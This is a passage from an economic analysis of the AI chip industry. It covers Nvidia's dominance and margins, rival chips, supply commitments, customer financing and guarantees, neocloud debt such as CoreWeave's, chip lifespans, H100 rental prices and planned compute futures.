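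Nvidia's customers have good reason to look for substitutes. In the third quarter of its fiscal year 2027, which ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year before. Its gross margin was 74.8 per cent, which means that, on average, a product it sold for $100 cost about $25 to make.

### How large the share is

The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* cites a 2025 estimate that Nvidia has over 80 per cent of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs) used in AI. GPUs are the most common AI accelerators. The estimate excludes the specialised chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres.

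Market shares measured by computing power include those chips. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds about 25 per cent of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of Google's compute comes from its own chips, called TPUs. Google's TPUs therefore make up about 19 per cent of the total, which leaves at most about 81 per cent for Nvidia, before subtracting the chips of Amazon, AMD, Huawei and others. These figures run to the end of 2025 and compare chips by peak speed. Epoch AI warns that chips with the same peak speed can differ in memory and software reliability.

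Nvidia's share of spending on AI chips is probably higher than its share of computing power, because Google doesn't pay Nvidia's margin on a TPU. Suppose Nvidia sells 70 chips for $100 each, while other companies build 30 equally powerful chips for themselves at $40 each. Nvidia would supply 70 per cent of the computing power but receive 85 per cent of the spending.

### Why a customer would design its own chip

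Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the third quarter. If Nvidia earned its average margin on these sales, the hyperscalers paid about $45 billion more than the products cost to make.

But designing a chip is expensive even if the customer needs only a few. Suppose an Nvidia accelerator costs $40,000, and a customer could spend $3 billion designing an equally useful chip and then have each one made for $20,000. The customer would break even at 150,000 chips. A customer that needs only 10,000 would save $200 million on manufacturing but lose $2.8 billion overall. High margins therefore attract new chips mainly from the largest buyers, whereas anyone with scrap copper could respond to Secrétan's high price by selling it.

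Google has gone furthest in replacing Nvidia's chips with its own. It has used TPUs in its data centres since 2015 and also rents them to other companies. Amazon's main in-house training chip is Trainium, but Epoch AI finds that every hyperscaler except Google still relied mostly on Nvidia at the end of 2025. Microsoft and Meta make far fewer chips of their own than Google and Amazon do.

AMD is Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs. The OECD attributes AMD's slow progress to its late start and to Nvidia's software and strong chips. In October 2025 AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with chips and gave it the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for almost nothing if OpenAI met certain targets. The share offer is in effect a large discount on the chips.

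Several start-ups have also designed accelerators, but the OECD found that none had won a significant market share. Nvidia can afford to buy their technology and expertise. In December 2025 it licensed the technology of one of them, Groq, and hired its founder. Nvidia's accounts for the first half of fiscal 2027 include $2.9 billion paid in connection with Groq. It spent another $13.4 billion, less than 8 per cent of its revenue, on research and development in those six months.

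### Huawei and the export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A Chinese company that cannot get a licensed chip at any price will accept a substitute it would not otherwise choose. According to the OECD, Huawei had an estimated 28 per cent of the Chinese accelerator market by 2025, compared with Nvidia's 54 per cent.

Nvidia's position in China has since weakened. Its forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 assumes no revenue from data-centre computing products there, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). American policy gives Huawei customers, but it also limits how many chips Huawei can make by keeping it from using the best foreign factories and machines.

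So far the loss of China has cost Nvidia little, because it can sell the chips elsewhere. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026) reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said on 1 December that demand still exceeded supply despite new export controls. The loss would hurt Nvidia more in a glut, especially if Huawei had by then used its protected home market to develop chips it could sell abroad.

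Huawei's growth is weak evidence that Nvidia's dominance limits itself. Chinese buyers looked for alternatives because the American government forced them to, though Nvidia's high prices may also have encouraged them.

### Software and a shared factory

Nvidia's customers mostly write their programs with CUDA, a set of tools and tested code that makes full use of Nvidia's GPUs. Another chip may be cheaper, but a company that switches has to rewrite some of its code, find the new errors and retrain its engineers, which could take months.

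The cost of rewriting CUDA software for other chips matters less to a frontier lab that runs a few models on hundreds of thousands of chips, because it can spread that cost over all of them. A small company that runs many different programs has much less reason to leave CUDA. The cost of rewriting also matters less for inference, which means running a model after training it. Inference is simpler than training, and buyers care more about its cost. For these reasons, some commentators expect it to increase demand for specialised chips, according to the OECD.

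TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all AI chips. In 2024 its leadership said that 99 per cent of the world's AI accelerators used its technology. Google, Amazon and AMD therefore compete with Nvidia for TSMC's factory capacity as well as for customers.

The last stage of production, advanced packaging, is especially concentrated. It joins the processor and its memory into a single unit, and Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that one firm does close to 90 per cent of it. Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share, so a firm with 90 per cent contributes 8,100 by itself. American authorities call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, and the index for cloud computing is only 1,410.

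He also argues that the main danger at such a chokepoint is losing the input altogether. Packaging is a small part of an accelerator's cost, so a higher price would hardly matter, but a chip designer that cannot get packaging has no accelerators to sell.

### The reservations

Nvidia has reserved a great deal of this capacity in advance. Its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*, for the quarter to January 2026, put its supply-related commitments at $95.2 billion. They were $279 billion by July and $390 billion by October. These figures may not cover exactly the same categories, but if they do, the commitments quadrupled in nine months. An August headline in Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*, implies that memory made up more than half of July's total.

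Nvidia's $390 billion in commitments would cover its production costs for more than three years at the third quarter's rate. But Nvidia expects to grow by about 75 per cent in fiscal 2028. If it does and its gross margin stays at the 71 to 72 per cent it forecasts for the next quarter, the commitments would last about 22 months. Nvidia therefore appears to be planning for growth, but a competitor that wants to use the same factories still has to wait.

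Some of the contracts pay for factories that might not otherwise exist. Nvidia announced in November that Kinsus, a Taiwanese company, would expand its capacity to make substrates for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. A substrate is the small layered board that connects a chip to the rest of the machine. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, with a target of reaching the full increase in the third quarter of 2028.

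Reserving a new production line takes less away from competitors than reserving an existing one. Nvidia's reservations resemble the potato traders' lease of every railcar only if they also take up capacity that its rivals need now, and the totals do not separate new capacity from existing capacity.

Nvidia also looks a little like Secrétan because it has promised to buy a great deal from its suppliers for years ahead. It has no stockpile to sell, but if demand for AI fell sharply, it might have to pay for chips and memory it couldn't use. Half of $390 billion is about two and a half times its operating profit in the third quarter, and that profit would be falling at the same time. Nvidia's losses would depend on whether it could cancel or postpone orders, and on whether suppliers would insist on payment from their biggest customer.

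Nvidia's customers reserve chips in advance. Gaurav Sharma, who runs io.net, a company that resells spare computing capacity, wrote that Nvidia had disclosed $1 trillion of orders for its two latest chip generations in 2026, with capacity booked through 2027. He says hyperscalers and frontier labs hold most of those orders. To the extent that the orders are binding, a rival with a better chip today is competing mainly for what customers will buy in 2028.

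### Has the share fallen?

A company's market share can fall while its sales rise. If Nvidia went from 80 per cent of a market of 100 to 60 per cent of a market of 400, its sales would triple, from 80 to 240. People at Nvidia would not feel that its dominance was undermining itself, even though competitors' sales would have grown eightfold, from 20 to 160.

Something like this may be happening among the hyperscalers. Nvidia divides its data-centre revenue into two groups:

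| Buyers | Third quarter, fiscal 2027 | Growth over a year | Share of data-centre revenue | Share a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | $60.1 billion | 71% | 56% | 69% |
| AI clouds, industrial and enterprise | $47.5 billion | 195% | 44% | 31% |

Sales grew much more slowly to the buyers that have their own chips, which is consistent with those chips replacing some of Nvidia's. But the neoclouds were also expanding very fast from a smaller base, and hyperscalers rent some of their capacity from neoclouds, so they may be using chips that the table counts in the second row. Sales to the buyers with their own chips also still grew by 71 per cent in a year.

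Prices are a better test, because real pressure from substitutes would force Nvidia to charge less and its gross margin would fall. The margin has instead risen slightly, from 73.4 per cent a year earlier to about 75 per cent. Nvidia expects it to drop to 71 or 72 per cent in the next quarter, but more expensive memory could easily explain this. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs have led the company to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028. If that means higher prices and customers pay them, competition is still weak.

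Substitutes have probably taken some of the growth Nvidia would have had at the hyperscalers, but they haven't yet forced Nvidia to cut its margins, eleven years after Google started using TPUs. Easterbrook's argument that monopoly prices attract new sellers is correct here, though the process has been very slow and the new sellers have mostly supplied themselves.

### Competing with chips already sold

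The economist Ronald Coase described another problem for a dominant producer of something durable in *Durability and Monopoly* (1972). He imagined one person owning all the land in a country. After selling some at a high price, the owner would want to sell more at a lower price to people who hadn't bought yet. Buyers who expected this would refuse to pay the high price. In the extreme case, the monopolist can charge no more than a competitive seller would.

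Suppose ten customers would pay 100 for a chip, another ten would pay 60, and a chip costs 25 to make. The seller would like to charge the first ten customers 100 this year and the others 60 next year. But the first ten can wait for the lower price. If a year's delay costs each of them only 10, waiting leaves them 30 better off than paying 100 now, so the seller cannot charge them more than 70 this year. If the delay costs them 50, they gain nothing by waiting and will pay 100.

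The argument therefore depends on how much money a customer loses by waiting, and for AI chips the loss is large. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Nvidia brings out something new every year and has published plans up to a generation called Feynman in 2028. Suppose each generation does twice as much work for the same price, so that the income from an older chip halves every year. A chip that earns 50 in its first year then earns 25, 12.5 and 6.25 in the next three, so more than half of its four-year income comes in the first year. A customer who buys it can still buy the better chip a year later, unless they lack the electricity or floor space for both.

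Yearly improvement also weakens the competition from old chips. If Nvidia sold the same number of chips every year and each generation were twice as fast as the last, the newest chips would do more work than all the earlier ones combined. If improvement stopped and chips lasted five years, the chips from the previous four years would do four times as much work as the newest. Nvidia would then compete mainly with its own older chips, and its customers could stop buying for a year without losing much.

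Customers do not currently seem to be waiting. The Vera Rubin generation brought in $20 billion in the third quarter, its first on sale. Nvidia's other data-centre products brought in nearly $88 billion, almost as much as its whole data-centre business had in the previous quarter. But chips were scarce, so a customer who waited might have lost its place in the queue. Coase's problem could return if supply catches up or progress slows.

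Coase thought a monopolist could avoid the problem by leasing its goods instead of selling them, because an owner that floods the market lowers its own rents. Nvidia took a small step in this direction in July 2026, when it launched a programme under which it helps cloud companies finance its hardware and takes a share of the revenue the hardware earns (Sharma). Nvidia therefore loses some of that income if newer chips make the old ones less valuable.

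### Financing the other customers

Nvidia has a strong interest in having customers that don't design chips. In *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) calls a broad group of buyers Nvidia's best defence against the hyperscalers' own chips. He describes the second group in Nvidia's sales figures as neoclouds and frontier labs, but it also includes ordinary companies. His point still holds for the neoclouds, because Nvidia can sell to them if a hyperscaler threatens to use more of its own chips.

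Many of these buyers need help to pay. Nvidia bought $42.4 billion of shares in other companies in the first half of fiscal 2027, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, though not all of that went to customers. Nvidia has also promised to pay $102 billion for cloud services and data-centre leases, including $32 billion directly to neoclouds, by Tunguz's account. Such a contract lets a neocloud show its lenders that it has a reliable tenant.

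Nvidia also guarantees some of its partners' obligations. Its largest guarantee is for a planned OpenAI campus in Ohio. In July 2026 Nvidia was discussing a $250 billion guarantee and another $350 billion of chip financing, which critics called circular (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). By August the guarantee had shrunk to less than $120 billion (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*). Nvidia eventually capped it at $105 billion, and it covers the value of the data centres, not OpenAI's rent (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*).

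A loan guarantee from Nvidia can work like a discount that only its customers get. Suppose a neocloud borrows $1 billion to buy chips, and Nvidia's guarantee lowers its interest rate from 12 per cent to 8 per cent. That saves it $40 million a year, or $160 million over four years if it repays the loan at the end. A competitor that offered no guarantee would have to cut its price by about 11 per cent to match this, even if its chips were just as good. The neocloud would then borrow about $890 million at 12 per cent and pay the same total over four years, $1.32 billion.

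Critics who call the deals circular say Nvidia is paying for its own sales. The criticism has some merit, but the deals are too small to explain more than a limited part of those sales. If every dollar of those share purchases had come back as orders, the money would have covered about three months of Nvidia's sales to buyers other than hyperscalers.

The larger worry is that a fall in demand for AI would reduce both Nvidia's chip sales and the value of its shares in customers, and its partners might call on its guarantees at the same time. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings* makes a similar point about Nvidia's growing exposure to the companies it finances. Nvidia is much safer than the Comptoir d'Escompte, which failed after guaranteeing purchases that could have cost it nearly all its capital. Nvidia's guarantees could cost at most $118 billion, and it had paid nothing on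 them by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). That maximum is about half of its shareholders' equity in July, and less than two quarters of profit at the current rate.

Kress said in November that Nvidia would be "disciplined & selective" in its support, according to Tunguz's transcription. Tunguz links this to a fall in the second group's share of data-centre revenue, from 45.3 to 44.1 per cent. But she spoke three weeks after the quarter ended, and a change of about one percentage point could easily be chance. If less support slows the neoclouds, Nvidia will depend more on the customers that are trying to replace its chips.

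### Antitrust inquiries

Sharma also writes that Nvidia reportedly paused parts of the revenue-sharing programme within weeks because it feared antitrust scrutiny. He doesn't name the original report or say which parts Nvidia paused, and his company would benefit if customers stopped relying on Nvidia. The pause is plausible, but his article is weak evidence for it.

Antitrust inquiries would have given Nvidia reason to be careful. French competition officials raided its offices in September 2023. In 2024 news organisations reported that the US Justice Department was asking whether Nvidia penalised customers who also bought from its competitors. In September 2025 China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions of its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. None of these inquiries had led to a penalty by the end of 2025.

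American law does not forbid a company from being dominant or charging high prices. Anyone suing Nvidia would probably have to show that it kept competitors out, for example by giving scarce chips or financing only to customers who bought no competing chips. Nvidia's investments and guarantees are therefore a more likely target than its 75 per cent margin.

Akimitsu argues that antitrust cannot reach the most concentrated parts of the supply chain because they are under foreign or state control. That seems too strong. China was able to impose conditions on Nvidia, an American company, because Nvidia wanted to sell there, and the United States could put similar pressure on a foreign manufacturer. But he is right that antitrust is badly suited to a shortage. A ruling against Nvidia's contracts might release some of the packaging capacity Nvidia has reserved, but it would not create more capacity.

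## AI chips bought with borrowed money

Many of Nvidia's customers need its guarantees because they can't pay for chips out of their profits. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, planned to spend $37–39 billion on equipment and data centres in 2026, about three times the revenue it expected, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). It has borrowed much of the difference. Debt ruined the Hunt brothers ten weeks after silver peaked, and it might also ruin a large owner of AI chips.

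Investors took this possibility seriously in October 2026. CoreWeave's shares fell more than 15 per cent on 14 October, and the yield on some of its bonds passed 16 per cent the next day. Insuring its debt against default cost about 10 per cent of the insured amount a year, which implied a nearly 63 per cent chance of default within five years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). That estimate assumes lenders would recover about half their money. If they recovered nothing, the same price would imply a chance of about 39 per cent. Sellers also charge extra for bearing the risk, so both figures are probably too high.

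### What CoreWeave owes

CoreWeave said it owed $35.6 billion at the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). BNN Bloomberg put the debt at around $50 billion in October 2026, which may include newer loans or other obligations. In the third quarter, the company's net interest expense was $846 million, or 23 per cent of revenue, and it lost $709 million.

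For most of its chips, CoreWeave signs up customers, draws money from a lender as it buys the equipment, and then repays in instalments. The lender's security is the equipment and the customers' payments. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*, took these interest rates from CoreWeave's latest quarterly report:

| Debt | What stands behind it | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|
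| $8.5 billion loan, March 2026 | Equipment serving Meta, and Meta's contract | 7% |
| $3.1 billion loan, 2026 | Equipment, contracts and CoreWeave's guarantee | 9% |
| $2.6 billion loan, August 2026 | Equipment, contracts and CoreWeave's guarantee | 11% |
| Unsecured bonds | CoreWeave's promise to pay | 9–10% |

The cheapest loan went to CoreWeave, but its repayment in effect depends on Meta. If Meta stopped paying, the lenders could take the equipment but, with a few exceptions, could not claim anything else from CoreWeave. Moody's still rated the loan A3, and Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Landmark $8.5B Financing Facility* (2026) describes it as the first investment-grade loan of its kind. At the other extreme, the company Fermi pays 12.3 to 16.9 per cent on loans secured on power equipment for a campus that has no firm tenant. Lenders seem to care more about who will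 pay the rent than about the hardware.

CoreWeave's customers have signed contracts worth about $132.5 billion, ten times its expected revenue for 2026. But CoreWeave must install the equipment before it can collect most of this money, and much of the total depends on a few companies. Microsoft provided 62 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to CoreWeave's share prospectus. OpenAI had signed contracts worth $22.4 billion by late 2025. That year CoreWeave announced a $2.6 billion loan that paid for equipment to serve OpenAI, and it would still owe the lenders if OpenAI stopped paying.

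Some big customers may also leave when their contracts end. Jeffrey Moerdler, a data-centre lawyer at Haynes Boone, warns that hyperscalers use neoclouds as a temporary source of chips while they build their own data centres. He adds that neoclouds sign 15-year leases on buildings but rent out chips for three years at most. CoreWeave has some longer contracts, so his description fits smaller neoclouds better.

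### Oracle and the hyperscalers

Oracle is also borrowing heavily to build for OpenAI, but it has a profitable software business to help it pay. Its quarterly report for November 2025 showed about $108 billion of debt and $248 billion of further lease commitments, mostly for data centres, lasting 15 to 19 years. Its customers had signed contracts worth $523 billion. News reports put OpenAI's share at about $300 billion over roughly five years. Most of Oracle's bonds are not secured by specific chips, so a fall in chip prices would not entitle bondholders to seize anything. The risk for Oracle is that OpenAI might pay late, or not renew, while Oracle still owes another decade of lease payments.

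Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta pay for data centres from operating cash, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). This is still mostly true, but they now also borrow. In December 2026 Amazon sold notes that pay only 0.75 per cent interest because lenders can exchange them for shares. Meta has arranged for a separate company to borrow on its behalf. This company issued $27.3 billion of debt, due in 2049, for a Louisiana campus that Meta leases (Wee, 2026, *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?*). If the leases end and the property has lost too much value, Meta makes a capped payment.

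Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, argues that lenders now ask whether a borrower could repay them from something other than selling compute. The hyperscalers could repay from advertising, shopping and software, but CoreWeave has no such alternative. The Hunts' lenders recovered their money because the family owned oil as well as silver, so the question is sensible.

### How the debt differs from margin

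CoreWeave owes its lenders nothing extra on the day that chip prices fall, whereas a trader with 1,000 silver contracts owed $5 million on the day that silver fell by a dollar. The October sell-off did not raise the interest on bonds CoreWeave had already sold, although the yield on those it issued in June rose from 9.675 per cent at issue to about 15 per cent by mid-October. At that yield, a six-year bond paying 9.675 per cent is worth about 80 cents on the dollar, but the bondholders bear that loss.

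A company can run into trouble when it needs to borrow again. John Atkins of the data firm PitchBook said investors disliked speculative debt that companies would have to refinance at very high rates (Phillips and Peck, 2026, *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*). CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that markets sometimes act irrationally. He may have been partly right, since an inflation report had pushed up interest rates generally that morning. But in November CoreWeave ruled out new unsecured debt for the time being (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*).

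Other companies have less time to repay. *Neoclouds Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reports that the neocloud Nebius took a 364-day loan while the market for riskier bonds was shut. Core Scientific, a data-centre company, has a loan of the same length with an unusual condition. It can draw the last $200 million only if its shares are worth at least $3 billion in total. This is about as close as these loans come to a margin call, because a fall in the share price could cut off credit just when the company needs it.

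CoreWeave has turned to its customers for cash instead. They paid it $2.1 billion in advance in the third quarter, more than its operating cash flow, and it expects about $9 billion of prepayments. Companies usually count such advances as part of operating cash flow. If CoreWeave does, its operations would have used up cash without them.

### What one chip has to earn

Suppose a neocloud buys a chip for $30,000, using $6,000 of its own money and a $24,000 loan at 10 per cent. It repays the loan in four equal yearly instalments of about $7,570. If customers rent the chip for 80 per cent of the year, or 7,008 hours, the instalments cost $1.08 per rented hour. If electricity, space and staff cost another 60 cents, the neocloud needs to earn $1.68 per rented hour to cover its loan payments and running costs, and more to recover its own $6,000.

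At a rental price of $2.50 an hour, a company that borrowed to buy its chips has about $5,750 per chip left over each year after running costs and loan payments. At $1.50 it is short by about $1,260 per chip, or $126 million a year for 100,000 chips. It would still lose less by keeping the chips on, because each rented hour brings in 90 cents towards the loan after running costs. Switching them off would save money only if the price fell below the running cost of 60 cents an hour.

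A neocloud in financial trouble therefore has good reason to keep renting out its chips, and so does a lender that takes them over. A default can ruin the owner without reducing the supply of compute or helping its price recover.

A long fixed-price contract protects the neocloud only until the contract expires. For CoreWeave's August loan, the customer contracts last three years on average, while the loan lasts about five. CoreWeave pays more for this loan than for its other recent ones, though CoreWeave (2026) presented the gap as a sign of lenders' confidence in demand for chips. The loan covered 70 per cent of the chips' cost, and CoreWeave repays it monthly over about four and a half years. If the monthly payments are equal and start when the contracts do, CoreWeave will still owe 39 per cent of the loan when the average contract ends. It will have to earn that amount, about 27 per cent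 of the chips' original price, from new customers.

The interest rate affects the cost of a rented hour less than the repayment period does. In the four-year example, raising the rate from 7 to 15 per cent adds 19 cents an hour. Repaying the loan over three years instead of six, at 10 per cent, adds 59 cents, so it matters a great deal how long a chip can earn money.

### How long do chips last?

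CoreWeave spreads the cost of its equipment over six years in its accounts, up from five before 2023. Kshirsagar argues in *Lifespan of AI Chips* that AI chips last only one to three years. The table shows what the neocloud in the example owes after each year and what its $30,000 chip might be worth by then.

| After | Loan outstanding | Chip value, six-year life | Chip value, three-year life | Chip value if it halves yearly |
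|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $18,800 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| 2 years | $13,100 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| 3 years | $6,900 | $15,000 | $0 | $3,750 |
| 4 years | $0 | $10,000 | $0 | $1,875 |

If the chip loses value evenly over six years, the lender could always recover the loan by selling the chip. If the chip lasts three years, the loan exceeds the chip's value by the end of the second year. If the chip's value halves every year, selling it would no longer cover the loan after the first year.

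Some of the evidence that chips have short lives is weak. Kshirsagar cites an unnamed Google architect who thought heavy use would wear out a chip in one to two years, or three at most. But McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, gives a failure rate of about 9 per cent a year, which she traces to a Meta technical report. At that rate, held constant and with no repairs, three quarters of the chips would still work after three years and 57 per cent after six. Older chips may fail more often, but the failure rate would have to rise very sharply to match the architect's estimate.

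Competition from newer chips is a better argument. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), a draft paper that makes the same case as Kshirsagar, estimates that running a model on a three-year-old H100 costs about five times as much as on Nvidia's newer GB200. If the new chip does five times as much work and rents for $5 an hour, nobody will pay more than about $1 an hour for the old one. That covers the 60 cents of running costs, so the owner keeps using it, but it falls well short of the $1.68 needed to repay the loan. A chip can therefore stay useful for six years and still not pay for itself.

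There is also good evidence that old chips stay in use. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, said in late 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully occupied. However, compute was scarce at the time, and people will use an old chip if they can't get a new one. If supply catches up with demand, chips that were expected to stay useful for six years may become uneconomic much sooner. Amazon had already cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, partly because AI technology was changing quickly.

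Lenders have settled on repayment periods in between. CoreWeave's guaranteed loans run for about four and a half years. SpaceX, which is leasing up to $51.3 billion of AI chips, pays 15 per cent at the start and repays the rest over 4.75 years at about 8.3 per cent interest. These lenders are unlikely to expect the chips to be worthless after two years, but they don't seem willing to rely on the chips having value in their sixth year either. They can also rely on the borrowers' other income for repayment.

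Kshirsagar calls the longer accounting lives a subsidy, because they let companies report higher profits and charge customers less while they win business. If Microsoft buys $40 billion of hardware that lasts three years, the yearly cost is about $13 billion, but spreading the cost over six years lets it report about half of that. This could mislead shareholders, but it does not help a borrower make loan payments, because depreciation does not change the borrower's cash.

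### Chips that are not yet running

Some critics think companies have bought many more chips than they can use. Feeley reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who owns land with power connections, has written about stranded compute in 2027. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that his company might have chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with enough power.

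A company can have many idle chips without hoarding them. If purchases double every year and each chip takes six months to install, 29 per cent of all the chips ever bought will be waiting to be installed, even if everybody works as fast as possible. With a three-month delay the share is 16 per cent, and with a year's delay it is half. To show that a company was hoarding, a critic would need to find chips that it left idle even though it had power and customers for them.

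CoreWeave does not seem short of customers. *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Intrator said in August that the company's near-term capacity was "effectively sold out". This shows that customers had reserved the chips, though some may not have been running. But a borrower has strong reasons to get them running. In the example, a borrower who left the chip idle for six months would pay nearly $3,800 in instalments and earn no rent, while better chips came on to the market.

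### Who would get the chips?

If CoreWeave missed its payments, its lenders could give it more time, or sell or take over the equipment. Lenders who financed the Colossus data centre of Musk's AI company, xAI, in 2025 have the right to take over its 200,000 chips and rent them out until they recover their money. McNulty doubts they would want to, because a large cluster breaks down constantly and its value depends on engineers who may leave when the company fails.

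A bankrupt company can keep running if somebody pays for it. Cyxtera, an American data-centre operator, entered bankruptcy in 2023. Wee reports that lenders offered up to $200 million to fund it during the bankruptcy, and that Cyxtera said its services continued without interruption. UKCloud, a British provider, went into liquidation in 2022, and the government paid to keep it running while its customers moved elsewhere.

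Neither company's main business was renting out AI chips, but that was the main business of Genesis Cloud, a Munich neocloud that is reportedly in liquidation (Bizety, *The Fall of Neocloud Provider Genesis Cloud*). It had only 24 employees and had raised $6.6 million, so its failure is a poor guide to what would happen to CoreWeave.

In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Kshirsagar expects a crash to leave the hyperscalers with more of the market. After the telecoms crash of 2000 to 2003, buyers picked up fibre-optic cables cheaply and used them for decades, but Kshirsagar thinks a start-up could not compete using old AI chips, and that only companies with plenty of cash could keep replacing theirs. He points out that ownership became more concentrated even with long-lived assets such as railways, where seven groups controlled two thirds of American mileage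 by the early 1900s.

Suppose four hyperscalers each own 20 per cent of the world's AI chips and twenty neoclouds own 1 per cent each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is then 1,620. If all the neoclouds fail and the hyperscalers divide the neoclouds' chips equally, the index rises to 2,500, above the 1,800 threshold for high concentration. It rises just as much if nobody buys the chips because they are worthless. But if each neocloud's lenders rent out its chips separately, or sell them to a different new company, the index stays at 1,620.

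This last outcome is more likely if chips have long lives, because an entrant could then buy them cheaply and still earn money from them, though it would also need electricity. Feeley expects the chips to lose most of their value and buyers to want the neoclouds' powered sites instead, which would favour large companies with good credit. Musk likewise predicts "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 neoclouds, but he is not a neutral observer, since SpaceX could be one of the companies buying their assets.

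## Renting and trading computing time

Lenders who take over a failed neocloud's chips have to rent them out at whatever price customers will pay. Someone who expects that price to fall might want to bet on it, as London traders did when they sold copper short against Secrétan. By December 2026 the large futures exchanges had designed contracts for this but had not been able to launch them.

### The cost of leaving a chip idle

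Keeping a chip idle is more expensive, relative to its price, than hoarding silver, because the lost hours can't be sold later and the chip gets closer to being outdated. The neocloud in the earlier example paid $30,000 for a chip, rented it out for 7,008 hours a year and spent 60 cents an hour on running it. If the going rent is $2.64 an hour, switching the chip off costs the neocloud about $14,300 a year, nearly half of what it paid. The Hunts could hold silver for a year and still have all of it for about a fifth of its value, even at the 19 per cent interest rates of 1980.

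Electricity is as perishable as computing time, but a trader who buys it has to resell it at once, whereas someone who rents chips can keep them from others by leaving them idle. The renter still pays full rent while they sit idle. An owner can withhold chips more cheaply, because idling them saves running costs. During California's electricity crisis of 2000–01, critics accused power companies of similarly withholding supply by claiming that they had to shut plants for maintenance. Pirrong cites one study whose evidence fits the accusation and another that disputes it.

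Suppose a company owns 25 of the 100 chips in a market, each chip rents for $2.50 an hour and running one costs 60 cents an hour. The company earns $47.50 an hour after running costs. If it switches off five chips, the rent must rise to about $2.98 for the other 20 to earn the same amount. Removing 5 per cent of the market's supply would have to raise the price by 19 per cent, which could happen only if customers hardly reacted to the price and no competitor had spare chips. The company would gain nothing from the higher rent on chips it had already rented out at a fixed price.

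Many chips stand idle anyway. The consulting firm BCG cites an estimate that some companies use as little as 5 per cent of the capacity of the chips they own or rent, even though customers reserve about 92 per cent of new data-centre capacity before it is built. Companies reserve too much because running out would be worse and because they can't easily resell what they don't need. The lost rent makes hoarding expensive, but it doesn't stop a company that fears a shortage.

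### What an H100 costs to rent

*AI Token Futures Market* (2026) reports that the price of an H100 rose from about $25,000 to over $40,000 during the 2023 chip shortage, and that this led to speculative hoarding. The evidence for the hoarding is weak, because the paper's only citation for it dates from 2014.

BCG reports that rents peaked at around $8 an hour in early 2024, fell to $1.96 by late 2025 and were back up to $2.64 in April 2026. At $1.96, the indebted neocloud in the earlier example would have had only 28 cents an hour left after running costs and loan payments. BCG doesn't say which index these prices come from, but it also describes an H100 rental index published by the data company Silicon Data. That index was 11 per cent below its January 2025 level at one point and about 25 per cent above it at another.

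Rents probably fell mainly because chips became much easier to get and newer models did the same work for less. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). New supply was enough to bring rents down by three quarters in less than two years, without anyone having to break up a hoard.

Then demand grew faster than supply. Epoch AI estimates that rents rose about 30 per cent between the start of 2026 and May, and thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. More expensive memory probably contributed too, by raising the cost of the new machines that compete with old ones.

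Even after the rise, prices remained below those of early 2024. *AquiLLM* (2026) checked the websites of specialist cloud companies in September 2026 and found H100s advertised at about $2 to $3.50 an hour. Still, the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, was renting for more than it had a year earlier. This is further evidence against very short chip lives, though it again comes from a time of shortage.

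### Futures that have not started trading

Three exchanges have announced futures contracts on chip rents. All three would settle in cash, so nobody would hand over any computing time.

| Exchange | Index | Chips | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CME | Silicon Data | H100 and B200 | Planned for 5 October, then postponed |
| ICE | Ornn | Several types | Announced in May |
| Nodal | Compute Desk | Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations | Still seeking approval in November |

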